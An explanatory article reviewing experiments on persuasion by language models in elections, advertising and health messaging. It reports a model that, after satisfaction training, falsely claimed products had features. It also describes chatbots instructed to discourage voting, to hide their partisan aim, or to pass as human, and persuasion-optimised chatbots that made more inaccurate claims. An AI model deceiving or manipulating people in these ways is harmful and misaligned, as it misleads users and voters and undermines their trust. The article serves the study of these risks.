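# Language-model persuasion in politics, advertising and health messaging

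## What persuasion by a language model is and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word or fragment of a word comes next. It writes by making that prediction over and over. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further towards a particular behaviour or score, which is called post-training. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to grade texts. A developer who wants text that gets people to click, agree or buy can train the reward model to give such text higher grades.

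Language models persuade in two ways. A model can write a static message, such as a leaflet or an advertisement, which the reader cannot answer. It can also hold a dialogue, responding over several turns to what the person writes. Either form can be personalised, meaning fitted to facts about the individual who receives it. Dialogue lets the model address a person's own objections, though it is unclear how much this helps. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experiments, describes one large study in which dialogue was substantially more persuasive than static text and two others in which it had no advantage.

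Political campaigns already use both forms. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, companies trained bots to sound like a candidate and exchange text messages with thousands of voters at once, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The bots answer questions on topics such as taxes or police reform and record what each voter cares about. An advertiser can ask a model for a different version of an advertisement for each kind of buyer. When Meguellati and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, advertisements tailored to the personality trait of openness made people keener to buy, but those tailored to neuroticism did not. In public health, Karinshak and colleagues had the still older GPT-3 draft appeals for Covid-19 vaccination and compared them with official messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Noels and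 colleagues describe both experiments. Models appeal to all these users partly because they can produce so much text. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, suspect that the scale and speed of such text matter more than how persuasive any single message is.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is an attempt to shift what someone believes, prefers or does in a chosen direction. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to weigh reasons, whether or not it involves a falsehood. Deception means causing a false belief on purpose.

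*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the umbrella term and divides it into rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound arguments, and manipulation, which includes deception. Other writers use the words differently, which makes it easy to misread their results. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) doesn't require intent, because a chatbot can change a belief that nobody set out to change. It cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot was sentient, which Google never wanted him to believe. Campaigns, advertisers and vaccination programmes do want to change particular beliefs or behaviour,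 so a definition that requires intent fits them.

A person can manipulate someone without saying anything false. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses this example to discuss whether a surgeon who picks the wording for its effect is manipulating the patient. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer or on a definition of manipulation. Most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are visible, but many philosophers say that manipulation must be hidden. In practice, honest and manipulative appeals also occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

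The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes is therefore not deception. Some philosophers require only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. Under this weaker condition, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades a friend that it is has deceived the friend if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. This condition suits language models rather well, because a model can produce a confident claim without any settled estimate of whether it is true.

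Deception takes four main forms, and an invented example can show how they differ. Suppose a town is about to vote on building a tram line, and a tram manufacturer pays for a chatbot to argue in favour.

- False claims: the chatbot cites a university study in which trams halved traffic. The company knows that no such study exists.
- Selective truth: the chatbot reports, correctly, that the next town's tram opened on time. It leaves out that the line cost twice its budget, so that the voter will conclude the project went well. Philosophers call this paltering.
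- A hidden sponsor or aim: the chatbot introduces itself as a neutral guide to the vote, and the company keeps its payment secret.
- False identity: the model writes to voters as Ruth, a local nurse who needs a tram to reach her night shifts. There is no Ruth.

Selective truth is the hardest of these to judge, because every advocate chooses which facts to present. A leaflet that openly argues one side omits facts without deceiving anyone about what it is. Leaving out facts is deceptive when it is meant to leave the reader with a false belief. None of the four forms includes false statements that nobody intended. Language models sometimes produce such statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and they can mislead a voter as badly as a lie.

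### Measuring a change of mind

A simple way to test the tram chatbot is to ask people how strongly they support the tram, let them talk to the chatbot, and ask again a week later. Suppose 1,000 residents do this, and their average support rises from 50 to 56 on a scale of 0 to 100. Now suppose the researchers had also picked another 1,000 residents at random and had them chat about cooking instead.

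| Group | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the tram | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Chat about cooking (control group) | 50 | 54 | +4 |

During that week the council announced free fares for children, and support rose everywhere. The chatbot's effect is therefore 6 minus 4, or 2 points, a third of what the before-and-after figure suggests. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the effect. If bad news had pushed the control group down to 46 while the chat group stayed at 50, the comparison would have found no effect, even though the chatbot had held support up by 4 points. Random assignment matters as much as having a second group, because if residents chose their own chat, the people who picked the tram might already have been becoming more supportive of it.

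The meaning of a result also depends on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group information cards that leaned towards one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to reading slanted information. If the control group had been given nothing to read, the measured effect would probably have been larger.

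Researchers report effects in several units. In an experiment that Noels and colleagues summarise, 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5% of people who had read an article by GPT-3. The difference is 19.1 percentage points, or a 78% increase, which is also correct but sounds far more dramatic. When effects are measured in points on a 0–100 scale, the average doesn't show how many people changed sides. The tram chatbot's 2 points could mean that everyone moved by 2 or that one person in ten moved by 20.

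To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers about the tram have a standard deviation of 25, a 2-point change is an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. A change of 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5 is an effect of the same size. But the result also depends on how much opinions vary. In a town where the standard deviation was 10, the same 2-point change would be an effect of 0.2.

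Studies also differ in what they measure. Many ask about intentions, such as whether someone plans to vote or buy, because real behaviour is harder to observe, but people don't always do what they intend. Noels and colleagues report that when Matz and colleagues tailored messages to people's personalities, the effects on behavioural measures such as willingness to pay were smaller and less consistent than the effects on how persuasive the messages seemed. Ratings of persuasiveness are the weakest measure, because a person can admire an argument without being moved by it. Readers rated GPT-3's vaccine appeals higher than the official ones, but those ratings don't show whether the appeals would lead more people to get vaccinated.

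Most of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people and randomly assign them to read a message or hold a conversation. This design gives researchers tight control over who sees what and guarantees participants' attention. Simon argues that attention is scarce outside the laboratory, where few voters will sit through a long argument about trams unless paid. Field experiments also use random assignment, but they take place while people use a product or receive messages in ordinary life. Researchers can record real clicks, purchases or habits, and people are free to ignore the message, but researchers usually learn less about what people came to believe. In both designs, researchers tend to measure effects soon afterward, and Noels and colleagues found few studies that followed up with participants weeks later.

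### Three kinds of evidence about deception

Even a perfect measurement of the tram chatbot's effect would not establish whether it deceived anyone. For that, a researcher has to show that someone ended up with a false belief, that the exchange caused it, and that somebody meant this to happen. This normally takes more than one kind of evidence.

Outcome evidence shows whether people's beliefs, attitudes or choices changed and, if there is a control group, what caused the change. It rarely shows whether a new belief is false, because support for a tram, a candidate or a brand is neither true nor false. The chatbot's 2-point effect would look the same in the table whether it used accurate figures or the invented study. An experiment can detect false beliefs when its questions have known correct answers. Schoenegger and colleagues, in work described by Noels and colleagues, had models steer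 people towards wrong answers in a quiz, and accuracy fell significantly below that of a control group. The outcome in that experiment was a false belief, and the models' purpose was known because the researchers had set it.

Text evidence covers which tactics the model used and whether its claims were true. Fact-checking can catch the invented study, but it will pass the sentence about the next town's tram opening on time, and it cannot expose Ruth or the tram company's payment without facts from outside the conversation. Judgments about whether a true statement misleads are also unreliable. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to label paltering, vague wording and similar faults in chatbot replies. The raters' agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Manipulative text also doesn't necessarily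 work. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics separately from changes in belief and behaviour, and found that the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict their success.

Model evidence comes from a model's training or internal activity, and it bears on why the model wrote what it did. Liang and colleagues simulated a shop in which the assistant had information about a product and the customer, who wanted a certain feature, could see only the price. Before post-training for user satisfaction, the model said the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where its information showed it did not. After the training, it did so in 67.9%. Where the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it the question in multiple-choice form and recording the probability it gave each answer. The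 training affected the accuracy of these estimates much less than that of the claims. It seems to have weakened the link between what the model could report and what it told the customer, which a fact-check alone could not reveal.

This does not yet prove intent. The models were small, and a multiple-choice answer is itself output, which might differ in the middle of a sales conversation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss the general problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably carrying out a learned response, much as an opossum plays dead, and need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. It is also unclear whether a model told to act as a dishonest salesman is deceiving the customer or playing a part, and many persuasion experiments begin with roughly this kind of instruction.

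Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's internal activity whether it is persuading honestly or using deception or manipulation. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on a model's internal activity to locate the point in a conversation where persuasion succeeded, but left deception and manipulation to future work. Other researchers have built probes for deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, cites findings that the performance of such probes varies with the setting and the type of lie, and cautions against treating a probe's score as a direct measure of what a model believes.

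For some deceptions, the model's state of mind hardly matters. If the tram company tells its chatbot to pose as a neutral guide, it is the company that intends to deceive, and its written instructions would be better evidence of that intention than any probe. The model's own aims matter when it deceives without being told to, as happened in the simulated shop.

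## Chatbots arguing for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had voters in three countries talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support one candidate. In the United States, the chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. In Canada, it argued for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, in the 2025 federal election. In Poland, it argued for Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki in the 2025 presidential election. A fourth experiment, in Massachusetts in the week before the November 2024 vote, concerned a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

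The journal published the referees' reports, with replies from David Rand, a senior author of the study, as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025). According to one referee, the US fieldwork ran from 22 August to 2 November 2024, ending three days before the election. The Polish participants said how they would vote in the first round, held on 18 May 2025, and in a possible runoff.

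The procedure was much the same in all three countries. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other), said how likely they were to vote, and picked the policy issue that mattered most to them. In the US, half of them picked a personal quality such as integrity instead. They then wrote a few sentences about why it mattered and where they thought the candidates stood. The researchers normally included all these answers in the chatbot's instructions, and they randomly chose which candidate it would argue for. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, participants answered the same questions again.

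### How far people moved

In the candidate experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked with a chatbot arguing for one candidate to people who had talked with one arguing for the rival. No control group chatted about a neutral topic.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in share choosing each candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
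| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps come from the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles who talked with the standard version of the chatbot. The other participants talked with altered versions.

Each gap in the table combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. If one moves people 5 points towards Carney and the other moves people 5 points towards Poilievre, the gap is 10 points, so a single chatbot's effect is roughly half the gap. The before-and-after changes in Canada and Poland fit this, at about 5 points for each chatbot. The effects were larger among people who began by supporting the candidate the chatbot argued against, who had more room to move.

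In the Massachusetts experiment, the control group's chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents of legalisation who talked with a chatbot in favour ended up 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents in the control group. Strong supporters moved 5.6 points the other way after talking with a chatbot that argued against legalisation. Among people with milder views, those who talked with the chatbot in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with the one against. The groups were small (only 99 strong opponents), so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but they are far larger than those in the presidential race. Rand suggests that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that another fact about either made little difference. That would also explain why people's views changed most on a little-known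 ballot question. Nobody has tested this explanation, though, and the three countries differ in many other ways.

The US chatbot was also instructed to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the rival's supporters from voting. Its instructions suggested reasons for not voting, such as that one vote makes no difference or that abstaining can be a principled protest. The encouragement slightly raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting, by about 2.5 points, but the discouragement had no detectable effect.

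Accounts differ on how these effects compare with those of political advertising. Petrova (2025) reported in *AI can change political opinions* that chatbots often outperform television advertisements. Rand was more cautious with the referees and offered to add that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US presidential race. If the comparison is with the effect of seeing an advertisement rather than none, the relevant figure is the effect of one chatbot, which averages about 1.4 points in the US. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, and Rand concedes that it would be a major challenge to persuade voters to talk with a campaign's chatbot, especially the opposing side's supporters, who shifted most.

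More than a month later, 84% of the US participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues tracked each person's change and estimated that 34% of the shift measured right after the conversation remained, or 25% if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their old view. But when they compared the two randomly assigned groups at that point, the difference in candidate preference was no longer statistically significant. The share intending to vote for Harris was still 3 percentage points higher among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, while the pro-Trump chatbot had no similar lasting effect.

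Lin and colleagues reasonably argue that the simple comparison is too weak to detect a small effect that has shrunk. In their simulations, it often missed effects that had lasted. However, the 34% figure is correlational, and it would also include people who changed their minds because they had spent eight minutes thinking about the election, whatever the chatbot wrote. Some of the effect probably lasted, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the immediate change.

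### Facts and personalisation

To test why the chatbots worked, Lin and colleagues instructed one version in Canada and Poland to avoid specific facts about the candidates. The gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. With this instruction, the chatbot arguing for Nawrocki had no significant effect overall, and his supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking with it.

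The messages make it easy to believe that chatbots persuade less well without facts. One Canadian chatbot compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener tending the economy. But besides facts, the chatbots' instructions banned counterevidence, critical thinking and any persuasion based on reasons, and one referee called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot persuades better when it can use facts and reasons than when it can use neither. It can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the reasoning, and it doesn't show that the facts had to be true.

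Personalisation seems to matter less. Another Polish version received none of the participant's answers and was instructed to give reasons that would suit any voter, acknowledging only briefly what the person had just written. The gap shrank by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is uncertain enough to allow a loss of 6 points, so personalisation may still help somewhat, but most of the effect clearly doesn't depend on it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages on US political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Chatbots can also use personal details clumsily. One in the Polish study told a voter that their "89/100 chance of voting" showed how well they understood the importance of the choice.

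A third version of the Polish chatbot, which was given the participant's details but no advice on how to persuade, did about as well as the standard one. The researchers also tried versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Llama and found no clear difference in how persuasive they were. A campaign could probably get similar results from an ordinary model and a short instruction, if people were willing to talk with it.

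### Inaccurate claims and a hidden aim

Lin and colleagues also had a Perplexity model with internet access score the accuracy of each chatbot message from 0 to 100. In the US, messages for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than messages for Harris. Messages for the right-leaning candidate also scored lower in Canada and Poland, but the differences were much smaller. Poilievre's were about 2 points below Carney's, and Nawrocki's were 6 points below Trzaskowski's. In Massachusetts, accuracy was high and did not differ significantly between the two sides.

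The US difference also appeared across twelve other models, so one faulty model doesn't explain it. When the researchers gave these models the opening messages of 400 participants, the replies in favour of Trump scored 49 points lower on average. Opening replies were also the least accurate in the original conversations, and the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate as it went on.

The checker itself could have been biased. Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 news articles that professional fact-checkers had rated, and its ratings matched the fact-checkers' average more closely than the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another. They also asked 801 Democrats and Republicans about its verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements, and the average response leaned towards agreement on every one. This second test is weaker than it sounds because people saw each verdict before judging it.

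A greater difficulty is that a low score can mean a false claim, a slanted one, or an opinion that the checker rated as unconvincing. The checker gave 0 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency, on the grounds that it was subjective and heavily biased. It gave 20 to a message about Trump's education policy that described a named mother in Las Vegas whose son had benefited from a school voucher. It called the story one-sided but did not comment on whether it was true. In Canada, the chatbots that had to avoid specific facts scored about 5 points lower than the standard ones, although they had presumably made fewer checkable claims.

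Lin and colleagues describe the pro-Trump chatbot as "much more dishonest" than the pro-Harris one, but their evidence comes only from what the chatbots wrote. One chatbot claimed that Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance. She had supported it earlier but had dropped it by 2024, so the claim looks like outdated information rather than a lie. The researchers asked for fact-based arguments and, in the US, let the chatbot search the web, which suggests they did not want false claims. It is unknown whether the model had any indication that a claim was false, because nobody examined its internal activity or asked it the same questions outside the conversation.

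The reason for the political difference is also unclear. Vargiu and Nai (2025), two of the referees, attribute it to imbalances in what the models "know" in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Alternatively, a model told to praise a candidate may stretch the truth further when there is less in the record to praise. That would be closer to deception, but these experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

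The case for deception is stronger when it comes to what participants knew about the chatbot's purpose. According to Lin and colleagues, the US participants were told beforehand that the conversation was a way to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", when in fact it was arguing for one candidate. The tram company's "neutral guide" had a hidden aim too, but here the researchers revealed it afterwards, and Rand told the referees that they did so before the election. Nature Asia (2025), in a press summary of the study, wrote that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which seems to contradict the researchers' own description. The hidden aim matters most where the chatbot discouraged voting, because a Harris supporter who reads that abstaining is a principled choice would probably take it differently after learning that the chatbot was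 arguing for Trump.

These findings do not establish that false claims were what persuaded people. Lin and colleagues found no association between a conversation's accuracy and its persuasive effect, and Trump's chatbot was no more persuasive than Harris's despite scoring lower on accuracy. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In a companion experiment with 19 models, however, the most persuasive ones also produced the most misinformation. The study did not vary accuracy at random or ask participants factual questions, and researchers would need to do both to settle the matter.

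### What weakens the effect

If people listen to a chatbot partly because they think it is neutral, telling them it isn't should make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. The chatbot, a version of ChatGPT, tried to talk people out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. It had instructions to stay truthful and did not argue for candidates.

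Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version also described the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him pictured with Trump. Participants who saw no message moved 1.20 points on a scale of 0 to 4, and those who saw the stronger message moved 0.86 points, or 28% less. The milder message reduced persuasion by 23%. A statement that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party, made no detectable difference.

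Participants who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued more. The message contained only true statements and real photographs, but the researchers chose them to give Democrats and Republicans opposite impressions of the same company. A rival campaign could use the same method against any chatbot, whether or not the chatbot is honest.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a neutral warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy and one on fifteen political questions, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, plus or minus about 11 points. In the second experiment, also telling some people which way their chatbot would argue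 had no detectable extra effect. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general.

The experiments measure the effect of the warning well, but they cannot isolate how much the chatbots persuaded people overall. Every participant talked with a chatbot that tried to change their mind, so there was no control group for the persuasion itself. The chatbot also argued against each person's initial position, except that researchers chose the direction at random for people near the middle of the scale.

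Suppose a resident's support for the tram is usually about 70, but one morning she happens to answer 80. She is given a chatbot that argues against the tram, and afterwards she answers 72. The researchers would record 8 points of persuasion, though she may only have returned to her usual view. Someone who happened to answer unusually low would get a chatbot that argues for the tram, and their return to normal would also count as persuasion. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects warned and unwarned people equally, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's change from the other's.

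This drift does not cancel out when the warning's effect is expressed as a percentage. Suppose unwarned residents move 8 points, 2 of them from drift, and warned residents move 4. The warning has removed 4 points, which is half of the total change but two-thirds of the real persuasion, so the 48% could be too low. Other calculations give lower figures. Orchinik and Rand also pooled their results in points, and the reduction was 2.1 points out of a change of 8.4 among unwarned people, or about 25%. The 48% is an average of percentages calculated separately for each topic and type of appeal, with more weight on the more precise ones. The safest conclusion is that a short warning removes a couple of points of attitude change. DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28% needs similar care, because they selected people who had just agreed with a misconception, and some of those people would have drifted back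 anyway.

Both results suggest that chatbots persuade partly because people do not think about whose side the chatbot might be on. For the candidate experiments this is only an inference, because Lin and colleagues did not randomly vary what participants heard about the chatbot's neutrality. Suspicion also does not necessarily leave people better informed. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34% of people who saw no message about bias completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger message.

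## What makes a political chatbot persuasive

Lin and colleagues found that election chatbots lose much of their effect when they cannot use facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), a larger study by several of the same researchers, measured what else makes chatbots persuasive. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. The models ranged in size from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most capable models of May 2025.

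Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The average chatbot moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People who talked with GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect a month later.

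Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking with the model. Conversation moved people further than the message did, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but their study was smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of this size. It is still unclear whether the back-and-forth itself helps, because a nine-minute conversation also gives a person far more to read than 200 words.

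### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. They compared open models, which anyone can download and modify, after giving them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Ten times more computation added about 1.8 points of persuasion. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that, for static messages, further increases in size add less and less persuasion.

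Among the commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. It also beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The two versions are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, which OpenAI has not described in detail. The researchers estimate that training a model with a hundred times as much computation as the largest ones would add 3.2 points, less than the gain between the two GPT-4o versions.

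The researchers also tried to train models for persuasion themselves. Their first method was imitation. They trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and this made no significant difference. Their second method used a reward model and worked as follows:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with how far each person's opinion had moved.
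2. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. This copy was the reward model.
3. In each new conversation, whenever the person wrote something, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored every draft, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. The same thing happened at the next turn.

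Suppose a resident tells the tram chatbot that the line will cost too much. One draft reply concedes the point, another compares the cost with that of a new road, and a third cites a figure for how much trams raise local house prices. If people in earlier conversations tended to change their minds after replies like the third, that draft scores highest and the chatbot sends it. The procedure doesn't check whether the figure is correct. The scores are used only to choose among finished drafts, whereas in ordinary post-training they would change the model itself.

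The reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger and more expensive to run. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference. The small model's gain matters more for misuse, because people can run models of that size on their own computers, where no company's safeguards apply.

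Persuasiveness also depended on which of eight instructions a chatbot received. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points. That was 27% more than the 8.3 points for the simplest instruction, which was only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the simplest instruction, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the person's views and listening to them).

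### Personalisation

Personalisation added an average of 0.4 points to chatbots' persuasive effect in the 19-model experiment, and none of the three methods tested added more than 1 point. Fears about political chatbots often centre on this kind of microtargeting, the use of personal data to find the argument that will work on a particular voter. The researchers put people's opinions and their reasons for them into the chatbot's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, party and ideology.

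An earlier experiment with static messages had found no benefit from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write to 8,587 Americans on one of four issues. Messages tailored to the reader's real attributes moved people 4.8 points and generic messages moved them 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. On sanctions against China, the generic message was clearly better, moving people 11.9 points compared with 7.3 for the tailored one. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a person worked no better than giving it one. Messages tailored to somebody else's attributes moved people 3.1 points, about half as much as generic messages, so a campaign with poor data might do better not to personalise.

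GPT-4 may have an inaccurate or stereotyped picture of what, say, an older Democrat thinks. The best argument for a policy may also be much the same for everyone. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics that their result does not rule out effective personalisation by AI. They had tested one model and one set of instructions, mostly with demographic facts. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT's messages, including political appeals, were effective when tailored to psychological traits such as personality.

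The best-known evidence in favour of personalisation has recently become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. People who debated GPT-4 with these details had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without them. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time.

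That comparison changes both the opponent and the personal details. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates their effect. The researchers originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but withdrew the claim in September 2026 after finding a calculation error. According to the *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), personal details raised the odds by 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The experiment is too small to settle whether personalisation helped.

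The 19-model experiment gives the most precise estimate, and it suggests that giving a chatbot basic facts about a voter adds little to its persuasiveness. Psychological profiles might add more. Basic facts may add little because the chatbot already gets some information about the person from what they write in the conversation.

Hackenburg and Margetts also deliberately built some deception into their experiment. They instructed GPT-4 to try to pass as human and, in the tailored messages, to hide that it knew anything about the reader. They did this partly because earlier research had found that people think less of a message once they know that an AI wrote it or that someone has targeted them. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

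### More claims, less accuracy

Since the instruction to supply information worked best, Hackenburg and colleagues examined how much information the 19 models had given. They had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the messages in about 91,000 conversations, which yielded 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate.

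Two professional fact-checkers did the same work by hand on 198 messages. Their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87 and their accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The checking model may have been more or less reliable on the newer models, which it rated as less accurate.

Chatbots that made more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information instruction, and fewer than 10 with other instructions. The reward model also led the open models to make more claims, although the researchers had trained it only to predict changes of opinion. Overall, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for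 75% among the commercial models.

The evidence that facts themselves persuade people is strong but indirect. The researchers assigned instructions at random, but an instruction to supply facts could also make a chatbot write more or sound more authoritative. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.99. Lin and colleagues' experiment also suggests that facts persuade people, but it removed reasoning along with facts.

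Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But the changes that made them more persuasive generally also made them less accurate. This was clearest when the most persuasive chatbots were instructed to use information.

| Model | Accurate claims with the information instruction | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
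| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation, which had not made them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points. The update to GPT-4o that made it 3.5 points more persuasive cut its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Newer models were not reliably more accurate. GPT-3.5 made fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-4.5, which was released more than two years later.

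To estimate how much a campaign could shift opinion by combining techniques, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the most persuasive mix of language model, training and instructions. These conversations moved people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. They contained 22 checkable claims on average, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

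The chatbots' text is strong evidence that optimising a chatbot for persuasion can make it less truthful, but weaker evidence of deception. Participants gave opinions on policies and answered no factual questions, so nobody knows how many false claims they believed. It is also unclear whether the models produced false claims in order to mislead. The information instruction called for high-quality facts, and the researchers did not examine whether the models had any indication that a claim was wrong. A model that produces 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of well-supported ones.

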